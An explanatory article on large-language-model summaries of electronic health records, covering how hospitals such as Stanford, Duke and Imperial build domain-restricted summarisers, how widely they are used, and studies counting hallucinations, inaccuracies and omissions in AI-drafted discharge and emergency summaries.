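# AI summaries of patient records in set clinical domains, and the physician review they need

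## What record summaries are for and what the AI tools do

An AI record summary is a short text that a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes from a patient's electronic health record, the digital file of their notes, test results, medications and orders. Doctors have always summarized records for one another by hand. In many hospitals the software now writes the first draft, and a clinician has to check it before relying on it or signing it. Most of these tools have evidence behind them only for a narrow job, such as one kind of summary or one specialty. How much checking a draft needs depends a good deal on whether the tool is being used for that job.

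### Why records are hard to read

Every clinic visit, ward round and specialist opinion adds a note to the patient's record. The record also accumulates laboratory values, imaging and pathology reports, medication lists and documents from other hospitals. In *Duke Health's answer to EHR information overload*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Jeffrey Ferranti, chief digital officer of Duke Health in North Carolina, describes records thousands of pages long.

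The notes themselves have swollen too. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, counted the words in 2.7 million notes from Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, a rise of 60%. Much of that text was old. By 2018 the median note shared 59% of its words, in the same order, with the author's previous note on the same patient, up from 48%. Clinicians had typed only 29% of the text themselves; templates supplied 56% and copying the remaining 15%. These are outpatient notes from one academic centre, and the series stops in 2018, so the 60% is no national figure. (Epic, the largest American vendor of record systems, estimated that its customers' notes doubled in length over the same years, but published no method.)

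Doctors have little time to read all this. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 100 million outpatient encounters in which clinicians spent over five minutes reviewing each patient's record.

### Who reads summaries, and which kinds there are

A summary has to fit its audience, so someone must first decide what it is for. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader et al., 2025) starts its review of the field from this point. A six-year decline in kidney function is central to a transplant work-up but needs only a few words in an emergency department summary. The importance of a piece of information to a summary is called its salience, and it changes with the reader.

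The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during a stay and why. The family doctor, the staff of the next ward or nursing home, and the emergency physician, if the patient comes back, read it when they take over care. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR* that other parts of the discharge summary often come from templates, whereas the hospital course is a narrative that a clinician composes from everything written during the stay. They also cite earlier research linking gaps in this narrative to disrupted handoffs, delayed care and a higher risk of harm.

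A chart review before a visit is for a doctor who wants the patient's history and any changes since the last appointment, and who may be seeing the patient for the first time. Some versions are designed for specialists. At Duke, oncologists can use a ready-made instruction to prepare for a tumour board (a meeting where several specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment), and transplant physicians have a different one.

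Emergency physicians work from a far shorter summary called a one-liner. An invented example is "68-year-old woman with a mechanical heart valve, on warfarin, here after a fall with a headache." Each of those facts changes what the doctor does in the next ten minutes. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, a model wrote one-liners for 99 visits in San Francisco, using notes from several earlier encounters. Emergency physicians who did not know the source of each version preferred the model's in about half the cases and the physician-written one in 38%.

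Summaries can also cover documents from elsewhere, such as referral letters and other hospitals' notes. Epic's pre-visit summaries can include notes received through Care Everywhere, its network for exchanging records between organisations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), 68% of the users Epic surveyed said that such summaries had shown them new information they would otherwise have missed. This is a vendor's survey about usefulness, and it doesn't show how often the summaries were right. Nurses also have summaries of the shift or the stay, written for the colleague who takes over.

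### How a language model writes a summary

The software first gathers documents from the record and joins them to a written instruction, the prompt, which can be as simple as "summarize this admission". It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses these tokens to calculate how probable every possible next token is. The software picks a likely one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. A paragraph of summary takes a few hundred repetitions.

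The probabilities come from training on enormous quantities of text, and the patient's notes shift them strongly, so most of the output matches the record. But no step in that loop checks a finished sentence against the notes. Where information in the notes is vague, contradictory or missing, the model still produces a sentence that would be likely in this sort of document. For example, many patients with heart failure take a diuretic, so a diuretic may appear in the summary of a patient who takes none. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) describes the output as "fluent whether or not it is correct".

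Extractive summarisation, an older technique, copies whole sentences from the record, so none of them are invented, though they can be outdated or the wrong ones to copy. Abstractive summarisation, which today's language models normally do, writes new sentences. Of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, 17 used abstractive methods and 7 used extractive ones.

Five terms recur whenever people discuss these tools.

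| Term | Meaning | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A statement in the draft that nothing in the record supports | The draft lists a penicillin allergy that appears in no document |
| Inaccuracy | A statement in the draft that contradicts the record | The cardiology note calls a narrowed aortic valve "severe"; the draft calls it moderate |
| Omission | Clinically important information that is in the record but missing from the draft | A note mentions a work-up for a kidney transplant; the draft does not |
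| Context window | The amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle in one request | The limit leaves room for only two of the patient's notes |
| Intended scope | The task, specialty, document types, patients and language for which developers built and tested a tool | A summariser for radiation oncology receives a psychiatric admission, which lies outside its scope |

The valve, the transplant and the two notes are real cases from the evaluation by Kahl and colleagues, in which ten physicians at UC San Diego tried Epic's built-in summariser on recent patient records in 2024. The other two examples are illustrations. Kahl and colleagues classify the valve error as a hallucination, while other authors use the term "confabulation". "Unsupported claim" is a convenient term for both hallucinations and inaccuracies.

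All three kinds of error are judged against the record, which may not describe the patient accurately. Rule and colleagues note that templates can insert default examination findings that no one observed. A draft that repeats such a finding is wrong even though it matches the record.

The context window limits these tools less than it used to. The San Diego tool ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could hold 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words of ordinary English, including the instruction and the answer. GPT-5.1, a later model from the same company, can hold 400,000 tokens. Cost now partly limits how much of a record a tool reads. Duke's summariser used to offer a search through a patient's entire history, at a median cost of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao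 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke replaced that option with a two-year window between May and July 2026. An operation from 2019 now reaches the draft only if a document from the last two years mentions it.

### What "domain-restricted" means

A domain-restricted summariser is one whose intended scope has limits, and the limits can lie in five places.

The most common limit on these tools is the task. Epic has separate tools for an overview of an admission (Inpatient Insights) and for the narrative at discharge (Draft Hospital Course); the 51-hospital Providence system uses both, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence launches 12 Epic AI tools*. Other tools are limited by specialty. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a system that prepares daily summaries for radiation oncology staff and looks for clinical trials that might suit their patients. The San Diego tool was limited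 by document type and took in only discharge summaries and notes from emergency and outpatient physicians. Limits on patients and language often come from the test data, without developers choosing them. Half of the 30 studies in the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues, which covers work up to June 2024, used intensive-care data, and 26 were in English.

These limits mostly describe what somebody has tested, and the software will usually still run outside them. Scout, the Duke tool, accepts any question a clinician types about a single patient, and in eleven months its users typed 46,485 different prompts from more than 20 specialty categories. Duke uses ready-made prompts for tumour boards and transplants to define narrower tasks whose performance it can track.

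The San Diego tool used the same fixed prompt for emergency physicians and primary care physicians, though the two groups look for different things. Kahl and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused some of the omissions. Lin (2026) reports a similar split at a health system in Hartford in *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*, a physician's notes from Epic's users' conference. Hospital teams were delighted with the chart summary and the drafted hospital course, but use in the clinics quickly fell. Conference notes are weak evidence, but this pattern is what one would expect if hospital and clinic staff want different summaries.

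### Summarisers and scribes

People easily confuse ambient scribes with summarisers. An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and writes the note of that visit, while a summariser works from documents already in the record. Epic sells both under one brand, with AI Charting as the scribe and Insights as the summariser.

The difference between scribes and chart summarisers matters most when doctors check the output. A doctor reviewing a scribe's note recently took part in the conversation and can compare the note with memory, but a doctor reading a chart summary may never have met the patient and can check it only against the long record it was meant to save them from reading. The errors also have different sources, such as a misheard drug name in a scribe's note or an outdated medication list in a chart summary. Much of the guidance for clinicians and some of the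 error studies concern scribes, so their figures may not apply directly to summarisers.

### How widely hospitals and doctors use them

The best national figures are American. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, of which 77% used generative AI, meaning software that produces new text. A year earlier the share was 31.5%, according to Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Scribes account for most of that headline, with 73% of hospitals using one. For summaries the numbers are much lower:

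| Use of generative AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ambient documentation (scribes) | 73% |
| Discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Chart summaries for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Chart summaries for transition of care | 26% |

The survey counts a hospital as a user whether ten clinicians have the tool or two thousand. Its list of uses also left out chart review before a visit, so the table misses what may be the most heavily used kind of summary. Epic said in February 2026 that clinicians used its Insights summaries over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025. Fierce Healthcare reported that by August more than 300 health systems were using Epic's clinician and nurse summaries. Oracle (2026), a competing vendor, announced chart-review summaries for its own record system that month.

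The split between scribes and summaries also appears among individual clinicians. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that, across 12 organisations that run Epic, 54% of physicians used AI to draft visit notes, while the typical use among nurses, at 30%, was summarising a shift or a stay. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI, but that figure covers AI of any sort, so it is little guide to the use of summaries.

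Some hospitals build their own AI tools. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts on 9 July 2026, and 1,768 clinicians started using it within 29 days. Over the eleven months that Yeh and colleagues studied, including the trial period, 2,635 people ran 80,465 tasks, many of which were searches or drafting rather than summaries. Among users who could be followed for six months, 46% were active six months after their first use. Stanford has a comparable tool, ChatEHR, which also works from inside the record. The University of Pennsylvania's Chart Hero was still in testing in January 2026, with a little over 50 users.

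Clinicians also use public chatbots on their own initiative, since these need no purchase, no connection to the record and no decision by the hospital. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, surveyed 1,004 British general practitioners in January 2026. Of these, 52% used generative AI in their clinical work, up from 25% a year before, and two thirds of the users named ChatGPT. Only 12% of users, or about 6% of all respondents, had AI summarise a patient's earlier documents. The respondents were a convenience sample from a doctors' website, so the true share could well differ.

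Stoiacovici and colleagues found that 56 of the 126 staff who took part at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. Of those 56, 89% used ChatGPT, and 70% used generative AI for discharge summaries.

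## How a tool is built for one summarising task

A language model that can summarise a hospital admission can usually also summarise a rental contract. It becomes a clinical tool mostly through the software around it, which selects documents from the record, fits them into the context window, adds an instruction and formats the answer. Some developers also train the model further on past summaries. Each step narrows the tool's intended scope. A doctor reading the draft may not notice this narrowing, because drafts rarely list the documents that the software left out.

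### Choosing what the model receives

At Stanford, the doctor selects much of the material to be summarised. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, the hospital's in-house tool, which pulls documents from the record by date, type of encounter, place of visit and other attributes. Users of its chat window first choose the data sources and a time range from a menu, so two doctors who ask the same question about the same patient can receive summaries of different material. In the first months after launch, about a third of sessions used every available type of data, and more than half included records from other organisations.

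Other developers choose in advance which records the tool will summarise. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for doctors at Mass General Brigham, a New England hospital group, who are admitting a patient with heart failure. The tool uses the patient's most recent discharge summary, admission note, outpatient visit note and echocardiogram report. It leaves out emergency department notes, documents from other health systems, and any laboratory value or vital sign that isn't written in a note. The pilot included only patients with at least five earlier notes and an existing diagnosis of heart failure, so it did not test the tool on patients whose heart failure was new.

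Developers at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, began by watching resident doctors write discharge summaries and noting which documents the doctors opened, according to Goldsmith (2026) in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. Their tool uses admission notes, ward rounds, specialist reviews, operation notes and results. After a first round of testing, the team dropped some nursing notes and the entries from board rounds, which are short team meetings about each patient's progress. They also removed every existing discharge summary so the model could not copy them.

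Software can also select text by similarity of meaning. *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) describes a system that splits each note into sections and converts every section into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a physician types a complaint such as "chest pain", the system converts that too and fetches the five sections with the closest embeddings. A small language model then writes a list of three critical findings, intended to be relevant whatever the complaint, and a paragraph about the complaint itself. Both draw on the same five sections, which is an odd choice for the critical list because the system selected those sections for their similarity to the complaint. The list could easily omit a severe drug allergy that appears only in a note about a skin infection.

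### Records that do not fit

A Stanford patient's record can run to 20 million tokens, 50 times what GPT-5.1 can hold. ChatEHR counts the tokens and chooses a model accordingly. If the text still exceeds the context window, the software splits it into chunks, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the responses. Most inputs are long, and only about 35% of queries had fewer than 120,000 tokens.

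Splitting the record lets the tool cover all of it, but no single request then contains the whole history. For example, one chunk might contain the note prescribing a blood thinner, and another the note explaining why a doctor stopped it. The method does not guarantee that the reassembled summary will connect the two.

Imperial used a version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token context window. When the notes from a hospital stay exceeded that limit, the software split them into five pieces that overlapped by 1,000 tokens. The model then had to delete repeated information from each piece without changing the wording or order of the rest, and the joined pieces replaced the original notes. Anything the model wrongly deleted at this stage was therefore missing from the notes it used to draft the summary.

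Researchers sometimes leave out the long cases. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, Rodrigues and Lopes (2025) used American intensive-care records and excluded every admission whose notes exceeded 7,600 tokens, which reduced the set from 47,006 admissions to 21,339. Their results therefore describe the less documented half of the stays, where a doctor probably needs a summariser least.

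### Drafting one note at a time

MedAgentBrief, a second Stanford design, builds up the hospital course in stages. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, lay out the workflow:

1. The model writes a first draft from only two documents, the admission note and the last progress note.
2. It receives the remaining progress notes one by one, in date order. For each note, the prompt asks it to find the important information, work it into the draft and attach a tag that names the note to every new statement.
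3. The model goes over the finished draft to find and correct claims without support in the notes.
4. The software turns the tags into citations that lead to the full notes.

A hypothetical patient arrives with pneumonia and goes home on a blood thinner. The first draft would probably include both facts, and the note from day four would add the blood clot that connects them. This method has the model handle each note separately, so it should be less likely to miss a short but important entry than if it read a dozen notes in one long prompt.

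Grolleau and colleagues tested whether the extra steps helped by comparing the workflow with a single prompt that contained all the notes. They used 30 patients who had typically stayed in hospital for five days. For each patient, senior physicians picked three facts that a good summary must include, and a panel of language models checked whether the drafts included them. With GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, the share of these facts in the drafts rose from 48% with the single prompt to 65% with the workflow. The share also rose with every other model tested, but the workflow's drafts cost more and took longer to produce.

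A rise of 17 percentage points is substantial, but the GPT-4o drafts still lacked about a third of the facts that physicians had called essential. Only 5 of the 90 facts were instructions for follow-up care, so the comparison gives little evidence about those. The physicians chose the facts from discharge summaries that colleagues had written, so some of the facts may never have been in the notes.

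The output always has the same layout, with a one-line summary, a short narrative of the stay and an account of each medical problem. The designers excluded standard patient instructions and any recommendation not already in the notes. This limit is sensible because a citation can support a statement about what happened but not new advice.

### A summary as a list of questions

The heart-failure tool fixes the content much more tightly. Its designers decide what a doctor needs to know about heart failure before any patient's notes reach the model. Their list, which they call a summary bundle, includes the ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat), diuretic use and past cardiac procedures.

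The method works like a grid with a row for each note and a column for each item on the list. GPT-4o first fills each cell with whatever that note contains about that item. The software then groups the entries by item, keeping the type and date of the note beside each one. In a second request, the model turns the grouped entries into prose, with one section per item. It is also instructed to flag conflicts between notes and to give references, which appear at the bottom of the summary.

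Developers can test and fix each item on the list separately, and they can adapt the method to another disease by writing a new list. But the tool omits, by design, anything the list does not cover. For example, a heart-failure list has no obvious place for a patient's recent cancer diagnosis.

Verma and colleagues piloted the tool with eight physicians, who answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had both the summary and the record for half the patients, and the record alone for the other half. They averaged 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was similar, at 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without. The pilot didn't demonstrate a time saving, though it may have had too few physicians to detect a real one. Seven of the eight physicians nevertheless believed that the summaries would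 save them time.

Those who relied on the summary for more of the questions finished faster. But they chose when to rely on it, so easier patients or clearer summaries may partly explain the difference.

Physicians trusted the summary alone for 83% of answers about past cardiac procedures, but only 28% of answers about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. Verma and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to confirm something in a summary than to trust that a missing item is also missing from the record. A fixed list doesn't remove this difficulty, because an empty cell may mean that the patient has no such problem or that the answer is in a note the tool never received.

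Physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom to use them, and some asked to see the source by hovering over a statement. ChatEHR had no automatic citations when Shah and colleagues described it, but they were planning to link each fact to its exact place in the record.

### Templates for discharge summaries

Imperial's tool writes two parts of a discharge summary, the clinical summary and the plan with requested actions. The developers wrote its prompt to match Britain's national standards for discharge summaries, from the Royal College of Physicians and NHS England. Four resident doctors worked on the prompt with data scientists over three rounds. In it, the developers instruct the model to spell out medical acronyms, some of which are ambiguous. For example, "PT" can stand for physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a clotting test) or patient. After the first round, each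 doctor chose one well-summarised case to include in the prompt as a worked example.

The standard content filter around commercial models blocked some patients' notes because it classified the language in them as violent, so the team had to use its own filter settings.

The share of drafts that doctors would sign exactly as written barely changed between the first and second rounds, from 53% to 54%. The share they refused to sign fell from 47% to 18%, but the second round's form added the answer "yes, with minor changes", which accounted for 28% of responses. The second round's drafts may have needed less repair than the first's, but the change in the form makes that hard to tell.

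The team ran the final test on nine cases it had not used in development. Doctors would have signed three of the nine drafts as written and five after minor changes, and they refused one. Nine cases is very few, only one doctor rated each, and the doctors had originally picked the cases from among their own patients. In three of the nine cases, the reviewer said that the notes lacked information and that they would have to ask the team that had treated the patient. Better prompting can't fix this when the information, such as a telephone consultation, was never written down.

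Dobson (2024), a poster from University College London, had already reported similar lessons. Clinical guidelines made good prompts, and a few worked examples could make up for a shortage of training data. The models handled language well but were poor at clinical judgement.

### Fixed tasks and open chat

Stanford's ChatEHR platform supports both narrow tools and a general chat window. Each narrow tool, called an automation, combines a fixed prompt with a fixed selection of data to do one job. An automation can run on a schedule, in response to an event or on request. The chat window uses the same retrieval software and models but accepts any question.

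Only the patient changes between runs of an automation, so developers can build a reference set for it. Stanford's sets contain a list of patients, the part of each record to use, the prompt and clinician-approved answers. The team reruns the set whenever the underlying model changes. It can't build such a set for the chat in advance, because nobody knows what a doctor will type.

Two early pilots show why such testing matters even when the task is narrow. One tool prepared histories for an ear, nose and throat clinic from a year of notes, and reviewers found two thirds of its summaries usable. Another drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses, using a prompt that the team had developed around patients with acute chest pain, and only one eighth of its summaries were usable.

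Stanford now has seven automations in routine use, including ones that find patients who might qualify for hospice care or a transfer and ones that spot infections after surgery. Summarising has become the most common use of the chat window, at about 30% of queries. Much of Stanford's summarising therefore happens in the chat window, where a reference set is hardest to build and the hospital relies on user training and checks of past sessions.

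The chat's one fixed element is a system prompt that the software adds to every request. It restricts answers to the notes supplied and rules out filling gaps with general medical knowledge. If the notes don't contain an answer, the model should explain that it may lie outside the dates the doctor selected. Stanford chose this wording from three candidates after a physician scored 150 answers about ten patients. The test questions covered diagnosis, interpretation of findings and treatment planning, which are quite different from summarising, but the team checked summaries separately before the launch.

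### Worked examples and fine-tuning

All the designs so far leave the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the task, such as thousands of admissions with the discharge summaries that doctors wrote for them. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In-context examples are a simpler method, in which developers place a few documents and their summaries in the prompt and the model follows the pattern for that one request.

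The best-known comparison of the two methods is now mainly of historical interest. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, tested eight models on four tasks. The paper later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The tasks involved quite short texts:

| Text to summarise | Required output | Average input, in tokens |
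|---|---|---|
| Findings of a radiology report | A brief impression | 52 to 160, depending on the dataset |
| A patient's question | One question of 15 words or fewer | 83 |
| Progress notes | A ranked list of 3 to 7 problems | 1,013 |
| A conversation between doctor and patient | An assessment and plan | 1,512 |

For the in-context method, the researchers searched the training data for the documents most similar to the one being summarised. They put one, two, four or more of these in the prompt, up to the limit of the context window. For fine-tuning they used QLoRA, which adds small matrices to the model and trains only those. It also stores the original weights at lower precision to save memory. Methods of this kind often train less than 0.1% of a model's weights, so a laboratory can afford them. The researchers could not apply QLoRA to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because OpenAI does not publish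 their weights.

Ten physicians then compared summaries from the best combination of model and adaptation method with summaries by medical experts. They rated the model's version as equivalent in 45% of cases and superior in 36%. The physicians never rated an unadapted model alongside it, so these figures don't show how much the adaptation contributed. The automatic scores did include unadapted models, and on those scores larger, newer or more medically specialised models did not always do better.

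The wording of the prompt also mattered. Casting the model as an expert in medicine worked better than casting it as an expert in wizardry or giving it no role. The researchers also had to state the desired length, because without it the summary was occasionally longer than the original.

Bednarczyk and colleagues dispute the claim that models outperformed experts, because of the experimental design and evaluation method. The short inputs are a reason for caution. Stanford HAI's news article *AI can Outperform Humans in Writing Medical Summaries* (2024) introduced the study by describing the volume of information in patient records, but the longest inputs averaged about 1,500 tokens, roughly the length of one conversation with a doctor. Condensing an X-ray report is much easier than working out which of 300 notes still matter.

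With newer general models, a hospital can often get summaries in the style it wants by including a few examples in the request, without fine-tuning. Context windows in the study ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens, so many of the models had little room for examples. Imperial could later fit four complete examples and the record of a typical hospital stay into one request.

Fine-tuning on past discharge summaries may also teach a model to include statements with no source in the notes, the error that developers most want to prevent. In the data that Rodrigues and Lopes used for training, the average summary was longer than all the notes it was supposed to condense, at 1,803 words against 1,553. Doctors had evidently added information that was not in those notes. Goldsmith cites earlier research in which 39% of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the inpatient record, some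 of it from the doctor's memory.

### Specialised training or a general model

Supporters of narrow tools say that a hospital can test them. If the task, data and prompt stay fixed, developers can measure the output against a reference set, which they can't do for every question a doctor might ask. Others reply that general models now match or beat models with specialised medical training, so developers should set a tool's limits through its prompt and data rather than through specialised training.

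Both views can be right. Stanford's automations use general models for fixed tasks, and the team can test them because the tasks are fixed. Whether training models specifically for medicine is still worth the cost remains disputed.

The best recent evidence for this approach comes from *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-4o with two medical models on 500 new test cases. About a quarter of the cases were summarising tasks. Doctors who did not know which model had written each answer preferred the smaller medical model, with 8 billion parameters (weights), between 45% and 92% more often than GPT-4o on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. On open-ended medical questions, the models did about equally well.

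A model of that size can run on a hospital's own computers, which appeals to institutions that will not send records to an outside company. But the study comes from John Snow Labs, which trained the medical models. Doctors wrote the test cases for the study, so the cases may be tidier than real records. GPT-4o was more than a year old when the results appeared.

Rodrigues and Lopes got the opposite result with older models. They fine-tuned Mistral and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on 20,357 admissions, which took nearly four days per model. They did not fine-tune the general models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given one worked example in its prompt, Gemini produced the summaries closest to the doctors'. The fine-tuned Mistral was competitive, but the open models' summaries often contained repeated or made-up text. The comparison was not quite even, because the commercial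 models' prompts also included a detailed list of headings, while the smaller models' prompts had only three short sentences of instruction to save space.

More recent evidence also favours general models, with a twist. Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, compared Qwen3-30B, a general model from 2025, with MeLLaMA-13B, an older model that had further training on medical text. They also devised a way to combine the two. At each step the new model proposes its 20 most likely next tokens, and the software rescores each one:

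*score = log p(new model) + log p(clinical model) − log p(clinical model before its medical training)*

Here *p* is the probability that a model gives to the token. Where medical training made no difference, the last two terms cancel and the new model's preference stands. Where training made a token more likely, its score rises. In one example about monitoring a graft in a patient's forearm, the adjustment moved "perfusion" (blood flow) ahead of "cardiac".

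For hospital courses, the results were as follows:

| Model | Average quality score, out of 5 | Drafts rated free of risk |
|---|---|---|
| MeLLaMA-13B, older and clinical | 2.91 | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B, newer and general | 3.93 | 30% |
| The two combined | 3.97 | 31% |

Qwen3-30B, the newer general model, did much better than MeLLaMA-13B, the older clinical one, and combining them added very little. Across all six tasks in the study, the combination beat Qwen3-30B alone on 8 of 12 measures, but for radiology reports it reduced the share of drafts free of risk from 65% to 57%. Language models did the grading, on 100 samples per task, so small differences deserve little weight. Qwen3-30B is also more than twice the size of MeLLaMA-13B and a generation newer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training.

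One result from the older generation of models suggests that the training once helped. On radiology reports, a general Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters scored 2.45, well below the 3.38 of the much smaller clinical model. On hospital courses, the general model scored higher.

Ronaghi and colleagues also looked at which words the clinical model changed in a task about treatment plans after operations. It had almost no effect on diagnoses and other core medical terms, but it did affect the wording clinicians use to phrase decisions and express doubt. If this holds for summaries too, general models already have most of the medical vocabulary they need, and specialised training mainly teaches them to write like doctors. Developers can teach much of that with a template and a few examples.

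A specially trained clinical model also costs more to build and update. Training MeLLaMA took 129 billion tokens and 160 high-end graphics processors, and moving to a new base model means repeating that training. A workflow such as MedAgentBrief can switch models without retraining. None of these comparisons includes a general model from 2026, and such models have improved considerably. A clinical model built on one of them might again outperform general models, but for most hospitals a general model with a tightly defined task is probably the better choice at present.

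That choice makes testing more important because it makes a tool's limits easy to change. Staff can edit a prompt or a date filter in minutes, but a reference set measures how well the tool works only with the prompt, data and model that developers tested together. Imperial changed both its prompt and its selection of notes between the first and second rounds, so the team could not tell which change had helped. Developers also don't often test beyond their own hospital. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting this kind of research, highlights the finding by Bednarczyk and colleagues that all 30 studies in their review tested models on their own data and only two also used data from elsewhere.

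## What errors the drafts contain and how they are counted

Physicians who check an AI draft against the record usually find at least one error, and they often find errors in summaries that other physicians wrote, too. Published error rates for the AI drafts range from under 2% to over 40%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted.

### Discharge narratives checked against the notes

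The fullest count comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 randomly selected hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a narrative of each stay from the notes. In July 2024, 22 physicians reviewed these drafts and the narratives physicians had written at the time, without knowing which was which. For each stay, two hospital physicians checked both versions against the notes for errors.

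| Average errors per summary | AI draft | Physician's version |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The drafts had 60% more errors than the physicians' versions, and omissions account for about four fifths of the difference. Hallucinations were no more common in the drafts. Some of the physicians' hallucinations may have been true, since doctors often add things from memory that a reviewer with only the notes must mark as unsupported.

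The reviewers nevertheless rated the two versions about equally, at 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5 for overall quality, and had no clear preference between them. They found the drafts more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. The drafts probably omit some information because they are shorter.

These were fairly simple stays. The researchers excluded patients who had moved between specialties or died, and any stay with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. After these exclusions and the limit on length of stay, only about 4% of the hospital medicine stays in the database qualified.

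In a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York, attending physicians also flagged more inaccuracies in summaries that had started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

### Emergency summaries of a single note

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, set a task that looks much easier. They took 100 patients whom the San Francisco emergency department had sent home, and gave the model one physician's note for each, typically about 800 words long. Two emergency medicine residents then checked every summary section by section. The study compared two models from 2023:

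| Share of summaries | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| With an inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| With a hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| With an omission | 50% | 47% |
| Without any error | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 contradicted the note far less often than GPT-3.5 but left out clinically relevant information almost as often, so a better model doesn't necessarily improve on every kind of error.

The 42% is probably higher than the hallucination rate a tool inside a hospital would have on the same task. The researchers used notes in which software had blanked out identifying details and, evidently, some medical words. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations they listed for GPT-4, the model had filled one of these gaps, for example with the word "headache". A tool inside a hospital reads the notes without such gaps.

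Most of the other hallucinations concerned what should happen after the visit. In 11 cases GPT-4 invented specialist follow-up, including rheumatology and neurology appointments, and in seven it invented advice about when to return. Emergency summaries normally contain such details, which probably explains why the model added them despite being instructed to add nothing that wasn't in the note. A patient could wait weeks for a neurology appointment that nobody had arranged.

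Most of the omissions were ordinary clinical facts. One in five GPT-4 summaries left out a physical examination finding, such as a heart murmur or a cut. Another summary did not mention concern about an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol), which is harder to justify by the need to keep a summary short.

### Studies that rate whole summaries

Other researchers asked doctors to score each summary as a whole, which is quicker and allows larger samples. The largest of these comparisons is from the University Medical Centre in Groningen. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's tool for drafting the hospital course. The tool, which ran on GPT-4o, wrote summaries in Dutch for 292 patients discharged from 16 departments during a single week in April 2025. Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each AI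 summary and its physician-written counterpart without knowing which was which.

The AI and physician versions had the same median total score, 14 out of 15. The AI versions were less complete, more concise and about equally correct. The clinicians also said whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%, which left 43 AI versions and 13 physician versions that at least one reviewer did not trust. A difference like this is hard to see in the scores when most ratings are near the top of the scale.

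Mehri and colleagues do not mention giving the raters the patient's record. Without the record, a reader can see that a summary is vague or contradicts itself, but cannot tell that a dose is wrong. The correctness scores are therefore weaker evidence than the error counts from San Francisco. The sample was also selective, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients who left the hospital that week had a finalised letter from a physician.

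A smaller Dutch study, *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries*, found that AI and doctors' summaries of 50 records were similarly complete and correct. The AI summaries were less concise, scoring 3.0 out of 5 against 3.5 for the doctors', the reverse of the Groningen result. How much a model writes compared with a doctor probably depends a good deal on its instructions.

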